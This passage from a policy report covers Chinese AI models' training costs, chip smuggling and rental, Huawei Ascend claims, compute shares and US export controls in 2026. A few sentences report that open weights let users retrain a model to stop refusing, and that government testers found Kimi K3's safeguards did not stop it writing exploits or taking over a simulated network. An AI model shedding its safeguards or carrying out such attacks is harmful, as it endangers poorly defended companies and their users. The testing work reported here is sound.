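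Wallstreetcn noted that Moonshot disclosed neither the type nor the number of chips it used to train K3. Moonshot used an H200 for K3's programming test, but it may well have rented that chip, since Nvidia had shipped so few H200s to China by then.

The US restricted this kind of access on 19 November 2026. The new rule closes a way around "existing restrictions on access to sensitive American technology", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide companies based in China with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. They also need a licence to ship such chips to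 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly three times as many chips, although 750 could still have completed the training in about five months. A model like K3, which would need 15 million GPU-hours on the earlier assumptions, would take 750 chips more than two years to train.

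The January policy on H200s appears to remain in force, since Morrison Foerster's list of changes doesn't include it. The firm also says the bureau makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier remote access, so a court may have to decide whether Chinese companies and their suppliers broke the rules before November.

### Training and serving on Huawei's chips

Huawei makes the Ascend series, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Claims that a model "runs on Ascend" usually concern inference, which is much easier than training. In inference, a few servers can run a copy of the model on their own. In pre-training, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step for weeks, and one slow or faulty chip can hold up the rest.

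Outsiders with the right hardware can check the inference claims for V4. vLLM is a widely used program for running language models, and its instruction page *DeepSeek V4 Pro* explains how to run the model on Ascend servers. A compressed version needs two servers with eight chips each and 2,048 gigabytes of memory in total. At 4 bits per parameter, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, which leaves room for the model's cache.

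Serving on Ascend still has drawbacks. The field study *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that the Ascend version of vLLM is a separate program that replaces large parts of the original. It has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and these vary by version. Supply is another problem. According to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end hardware limited how many V4-Pro requests it could handle. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to lower the model's price later in the year as Huawei made more of its new Ascend 950 chips. This suggests that DeepSeek planned to serve customers on those chips.

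The evidence for training V4 on Ascend is weaker. A few hours after the preview came out, Huawei said its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training, Baptista reported. V4-Flash's pre-training took only about a quarter as much compute as V4-Pro's. "Part" could mean some of the pre-training or only a late stage of post-training, and nobody has published how the work was divided between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, according to Quartz (2026). Huawei also has an interest in making the claim, because it sells the chips.

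DeepSeek is more cautious in its own report, which says it validated its method of spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), on a local government website, presented this as part of a shift away from Nvidia. But the results that follow in the report, as quoted by the forum user nsoonhui, are speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times for general inference and up to 1.96 times for tasks such as generating answers during reinforcement learning. Neither figure is for pre-training. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the technology news site The Register also read the passage as covering inference and possibly reinforcement learning.

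The same summary says DeepSeek had earlier tried to train models on Huawei's chips and reportedly went back to Nvidia because of problems with chip quality, slow connections between chips and immature software. Those problems matter most in long training runs on large clusters. The South China Morning Post, in its report on Huawei's work with DeepSeek, still described the most advanced Chinese models as dependent on American chips for training.

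Post-training on Ascend seems feasible. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on a large Ascend system, adjusting all their parameters. This shows what the hardware could do by July 2026, three months after the preview, but not how DeepSeek trained the original models.

Z.ai has made a stronger claim about a much smaller model. In January 2026 it said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, entirely on Ascend chips. It said that GLM-5, the large language model it released the following month, could run on Ascend and other Chinese chips, which is a claim about inference. Some commentators conflated the two claims and said that the whole GLM series had been trained on Huawei's chips.

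### How hidden chips would change the cost

DeepSeek's figure of $2 per GPU-hour is what a customer might pay to rent an H800 on an open market. Smuggled chips have no open-market price. Their buyers have to pay dealers for the risk and extra transport, and probably can't rely on Nvidia for repairs.

Even so, hidden chips would have a limited effect on the final-run cost. If DeepSeek had really trained V3 on smuggled H100s and each hour cost twice as much, the run would have cost about $11 million, still far less than Llama's. With Blackwells, the cost might hardly change, because a chip that costs twice as much per hour but is twice as fast would finish the run for the same total.

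The total development cost could change far more. Buying 10,000 undisclosed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $300 million. V3's cost should include only the time the chips spent on V3, but three months of V3 experiments on all 10,000 would add $44 million at $2 per chip per hour, nearly eight times the published figure.

DeepSeek's reported finances put a rough limit on how many Blackwells it could have bought in 2025. The company reportedly spent about $170 million on AI infrastructure that year. If a Blackwell cost $40,000, then 3,000 of them would have cost $120 million, and 5,000 would have cost $200 million, more than the whole budget. DeepSeek could have bought 3,000, but that would have left little for other infrastructure unless High-Flyer paid for some of the chips.

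### What evidence could settle the matter?

- **Customs and court records.** Export papers from the countries where the servers first stood could show which chips arrived there, and an inspection could show whether they are still in place. A prosecution could name the buyers and follow the payments. Even a conviction for smuggling might not show which model the chips trained.
- **Company filings.** DeepSeek's planned stock market prospectus should give the value of its computing equipment and may name its main suppliers. Auditors normally check that large assets exist. Chips that belong to High-Flyer or to a rental company might appear only as a fee.
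- **Published code.** Programmers write the fastest routines for a particular generation of chip, and Blackwells can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers while Hoppers can't. Code for Blackwells would be a clue, but a weak one, because DeepSeek could have written it for foreign customers who own such chips lawfully.
- **Location data.** Nvidia is developing a feature to track where Blackwells and later chips are, according to The Decoder. It could expose smuggled chips that are still in use, if their owners can't avoid installing it.
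- **The US government's own evidence.** Officials could publish serial numbers, purchase records or a description of what they know about the Inner Mongolia site. Satellite images alone would not be enough, since they can show a data centre and its power supply but not which chips are inside.

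## What do cheap Chinese models imply for export controls and the spread of frontier capabilities?

Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers and raised their costs, but they haven't kept near-frontier models out of China. They also can't keep anyone else from getting those models once a Chinese developer publishes the weights. Chip restrictions are better at limiting how many experiments a company can try and how many copies of a model it can run. The United States is still far ahead in total computing power.

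### Why cheaper training helps both followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. A developer's money buys a number of operations, which depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations then produce a level of performance, which depends on the quality of the algorithms:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment))

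Here fₕ converts dollars into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time, with two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets can reach new levels of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a student could afford it, but the largest companies had moved on to far more capable systems.

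Suppose an American lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one, and better algorithms make each operation four times as productive every year, which is Amodei's guess at the rate of progress. Suppose also that both labs keep their compute constant and learn of every improvement immediately. The table shows each lab's effective compute, which is its number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the start.

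| Time | Chinese lab | American lab |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10 |
| 12 months | 4 | 40 |
| 20 months | 10 | 100 |
| 24 months | 16 | 160 |

The Chinese lab reaches the American lab's starting level after 20 months, but by then the American lab is at 100 and still ten times ahead. If the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and both grow by a factor of G each year, the lag of L years satisfies Gᴸ = R, so:

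L = log R ÷ log G

In practice, labs' compute budgets also grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both labs' compute grows at that rate, G is 4 × 2.5 = 10, and the lag is 12 months. With the slower 2.8-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues measured, the lag is 14 months. Faster growth shortens the lag because the leader passed the follower's current level more recently.

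Export controls are meant to increase R. If the American lab's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year while the Chinese lab's stays constant, the 12-month lag becomes 17 months after one year and almost 22 after two.

Copying and distillation reduce R. If training on the American lab's outputs makes the Chinese lab's compute twice as effective, R falls from 10 to 5 and the lag falls from 12 months to just over eight. If it makes the compute three times as effective, the lag is about six months. Secrecy has the opposite effect. If the Chinese lab's algorithms are always six months out of date, its compute is half as effective and the lag grows to almost 16 months.

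The real lag is shorter than the example suggests. At the same growth rate, a lag of four to eight months means an effective difference of only 2.2-fold to 4.6-fold, but OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on research computing. Distillation and published research could explain part of the discrepancy. The example also assumes that a lab puts all its compute into one line of models, while OpenAI spreads its compute over many projects.

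Followers can also catch up where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute now gains the leader almost nothing. Competition mathematics, where Chinese and American models both score above 90 percent, is close to such a ceiling, and much everyday programming may be too. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

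### How much computing power does each country have?

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 14 percent, mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip imports | 72% | About 10% | Where AI compute has ended up since 2022, including Chinese-made chips |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Over 70% | Just over 5% | Chips owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones; the US figure covers five companies |
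| Federal Reserve | 74% | 14% | High-end capacity in 2025 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and the second from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Just Security cites the third. In its data on AI computing, the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

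Researchers usually express such totals in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total was about 20 million. China's 5 percent would be about 1 million.

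Smuggling could add a lot to this. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. Trade records offer some support for this. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

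Renting compute may be just as important. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by more than 60 percent. If so, China's share would rise from 10 to about 16 percent and the American share would fall to about 66 percent, a ratio of roughly four to one. In the example above, that ratio gives a lag of about seven months, well within the range testers have measured. The match may be a coincidence, since countries don't train models as single labs, but it shows how much the November rule on remote access could matter.

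China's own chips add much less. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027, even though it assumes far more production than public estimates do. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

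### Where computing power matters after training

A company that has trained one strong model still needs chips to improve and run it. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue that a company with more chips can run more experiments. It can also have its model generate and check more solutions, which become training data for the next model.

Running models at scale depends even more directly on the number of chips. In a leaked transcript examined in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion with mostly V4-Flash. Demand for DeepSeek's paid services is about 3 to 10 trillion tokens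 a day, so the chips could plausibly serve all its paying customers.

Agents would use up that capacity faster. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on attacking a simulated company network and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If each attempt used the full allowance, DeepSeek's fleet could run between 31,000 and 48,000 attempts a day with V4 Pro. An American company with 25 times the capacity could run around a million, or use the same number of agents to look for flaws in its own software. scaling01 argues that in a conflict, a country with a million Blackwells could run more copies of an equally good model, and run them faster, than a country with only older chips.

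But limiting China's total compute does little against small-scale misuse of a published model, because a small group of criminals doesn't need much compute. At K3's price of 30 cents per million cached tokens, rereading 100 million tokens costs about $30, plus the cost of new input and output.

### Have the controls failed?

Opponents of the controls argue that the United States restricted chips to stop China from building models close to the frontier, that China built them anyway, and that the restrictions therefore failed and now only reduce American companies' sales. In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei manager says that Chinese chipmakers have largely overcome the American curbs and that Chinese models rival American ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive in the first years of the controls, has long favoured looser rules. Both companies have a commercial interest in the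 question.

Amodei rejects the first premise. He writes that the controls are meant to stop China from getting millions of chips, and were never designed to keep out the few tens of thousands that a model like V3 needs. In January 2025 he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. They might then use it to build even better AI and make their lead last.

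Lin and Heim add that V3 was a test of the first version of the rules, which still allowed sales of H800s. If DeepSeek had been limited to the much slower H20s, V3 would have been harder to train.

That defence was convincing in early 2025 but has weakened since. DeepSeek released V4 and Moonshot released K3 more than two years after the H800 ban, and both models are close enough to the frontier to worry American officials. Amodei also wrote that China could hide $1 billion of smuggling but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be worth about $20 billion if they were all H100s at $30,000 each, or about $12 billion if all were Blackwells at $40,000 each. If that estimate is even roughly right, enforcement has been much weaker than he assumed.

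So the controls have failed to keep strong models out of China, but without them China could have bought millions of chips openly. The IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January rule on H200s alone could allow exports of up to a million chips. That would have increased China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 by about half.

### Does the remaining lag show that the controls work?

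Supporters of the controls point out that Chinese models are still months behind, that Chinese developers blame a shortage of chips, and that the controls cause the shortage. RAND reports that Liang has called "the embargo on high-end chips" DeepSeek's main constraint, which is good evidence because he had little to gain by admitting it. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* described caution among Chinese experts about overtaking the United States. Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions and DeepSeek's peak prices also suggest that the shortage is real.

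The lag itself is weaker evidence. Epoch AI finds that China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen, which in the two-lab example should have lengthened the lag. On most tests, the lag has instead shortened since early 2025. Either Chinese developers have made up for the missing chips with distillation, shared research and smuggled or rented hardware, or compute matters less to performance than supporters of the controls think. A Chinese lag would probably exist even without controls, since American companies started earlier and spend more.

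Some of the shortage in 2026 is also Beijing's choice. President Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping that China hadn't bought H200s "because they chose not to". Brookings' *Ball game's over* explains that Chinese regulators no longer consider American chip companies reliable partners, and wouldn't let Chinese developers depend on them again even if the developers wanted to. The controls probably helped create this distrust. Because of it, loosening the controls now would give China fewer chips than the licences allow, and the lag can't be credited entirely to American policy.

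### Did the controls make China more self-reliant?

Another criticism is that the controls worked at first but eventually harmed American interests by forcing Chinese companies to write more efficient software and buy Chinese chips. Lin and Heim reply that scarcity gives engineers a reason to save compute, but leaves them fewer chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. They argue that if scarcity were an advantage overall, small start-ups would lead the field instead of companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips.

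This answers the claim about software reasonably well, but the claim about chips has more support. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia in the past year as the largest source of new AI compute in China, measured by rated speed, after the United States tightened its rules on the H20. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates the training compute at about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the same as V4-Pro's, and considers Meituan's account feasible and consistent. LongCat 2.0 performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

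Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest Ascend 950DT chips could pre-train a model of K3's size in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically do it in five days. A company would need such a cluster for many months to run its experiments as well. Cunningham concludes that export controls increasingly affect how Chinese companies design their models and may no longer determine whether they can build them.

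Liao goes further in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, arguing that Huawei doesn't need to match Nvidia chip for chip because it can connect many weaker chips into large systems. That is plausible for one company's cluster but not for a whole country, which first has to make the chips. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of high-speed memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

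Selling China more American chips might not stop its move to Huawei. The IFP argues that Beijing will guarantee demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States does, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Brookings, which criticises American policy from the opposing position, agrees that Beijing won't let Nvidia recover its old position in China. The controls probably sped up China's effort to replace American chips, but repealing them is unlikely to reverse it.

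### The routes that chip controls don't cover

Just Security argues that distillation undercuts chip export controls, because a Chinese developer can train its model on the outputs of an American one, obtained through an API, and so benefit from American computing without owning the hardware. But the developer still needs chips to train a strong base model, so distillation helps it do more with scarce chips but doesn't replace them.

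Open weights are a bigger gap in export controls. Chip controls can delay Moonshot's completion of a model, but once it publishes the weights, the capability is available in every country. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes the spread of cheap, near-frontier open models as China's deliberate response to its limited computing power. If China can't serve the whole world from its own data centres, it can let foreign companies run its models on theirs, including on American chips.

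Export controls alone can't limit the spread of capabilities through published weights, and the problem isn't particular to China. Pilz and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 as their example of a release that gave outsiders unrestricted access. They call this kind of spread immediate and irreversible, and recommend giving trusted researchers controlled access instead. However, independent testers would then no longer be able to examine models like K3 freely on their own hardware.

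### What does a lag of some months buy?

A lag gives defenders time to prepare. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its newest model can warn the government and use the model to fix weaknesses before criminals can use an equally capable one.

For hacking, this period was recently about seven months, from Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Seven months is enough to fix many flaws in widely used software, but hospitals and small companies often take longer to install the fixes. The time would have been much less useful if Anthropic or its partners had kept what they learned to themselves.

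Once a model's weights are released, the developer's safeguards offer little protection. A company that serves a model through an API can block requests and close accounts, but a user with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. K3's safeguards were weak even before its release. UK AISI and CAISI found that they didn't prevent the model from developing software exploits or carrying out simulated attacks. In one simulated attack, K3 took over the entire network, but the network had no active defenders, so the result is stronger evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected companies than to large ones.

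A few months would help defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields favour the attacker, because even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design. In such fields they recommend other barriers, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and restricting access to laboratory equipment.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap on long tasks. scaling01 writes that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model four to eight months behind could complete tasks only a half to a quarter as long.

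### How mistakes about cost and performance distort policy

Officials who overstate how close Chinese models are to American ones may give up export controls that still limit how many chips China has, or press American companies to skip safety tests because they believe a rival is only weeks behind. Officials who understate it may prepare too late. In September 2025 the commerce secretary said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", but anyone who planned on a lag of years would have been unprepared for K3.1 Pro.

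Errors about cost also distort views of export controls. Someone who takes $5.6 million as the total cost of developing a frontier model will expect hundreds of companies and dozens of governments to build one, and will see little point in controlling chips. If they instead charge all of DeepSeek's estimated $1.6 billion in servers to V3, they will conclude that only a few giant companies can compete, and may treat every cheap model as proof of smuggling or theft. A total in the tens of millions of dollars for V3's computing supports neither view. Many large companies could afford that, but most would still lack the engineers and chips.

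Rules based on training compute also need accurate figures. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Cunningham estimates that K3's pre-training used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a quarter of that threshold. A rule meant to cover the most capable models could therefore miss K3, which two governments thought worth testing for hacking ability.

### What governments did in 2026

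American policy loosened at the start of the year and tightened towards the end.

| Month | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January | Case-by-case licences for H200 sales to China | Adopted |
| April | White House plan to share intelligence on distillation with American companies | Announced |
| August | Four Senate bills on export controls, China's AI capabilities and espionage | Introduced |
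| September | Advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation | Published |
| November | Licences for remote access to advanced chips | Adopted |
| December | AI Overwatch Act, Chip Security Act and Match Act | In the House's final defence bill |

The August package would also have the government track China's AI capabilities, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). Such tracking could reduce the errors described above. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats pressed Trump in September over his dealings with Xi as the two leaders met.

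The December bills go furthest. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the package also targets chipmaking equipment from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. Existing rules already bar Blackwell sales to China, so the act would mainly stop the president from relaxing those rules. H200 sales could still be allowed. By 9 December, Congress was on track to pass the package within days. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill. This time, lawmakers had just questioned Huang over whether he knowingly helped divert chips to China.

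Action on distillation has been milder. The White House's April plan, as Axios described it, relied on sharing the attackers' tactics with American companies and helping them build defences. Just Security argues that this doesn't deter anyone and proposes three steps:

1. Put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which would require a licence for exports to them and override the January policy on H200s. Z.ai's parent, Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025.
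2. Issue an executive order that bans American cloud companies from selling them computing for training, and that allows sanctions on the people who ran the distillation campaigns.
3. If the companies continue, block their dealings with the American financial system.

Zhipu's case is a reason to doubt the first step. The company had been on the list for about a year and a half when it released GLM-5.2, which briefly made it the leading open-weight developer. Just Security concedes that listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the restrictions, and that Beijing could retaliate by limiting rare earth exports. Sanctions also couldn't recall weights already published.

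Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains when Congress moved to add them to the defence package in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a US strategy of restricting the most advanced chips while promoting complete packages of American AI technology abroad. Those packages will have to compete with Chinese models that foreign governments can download for free.
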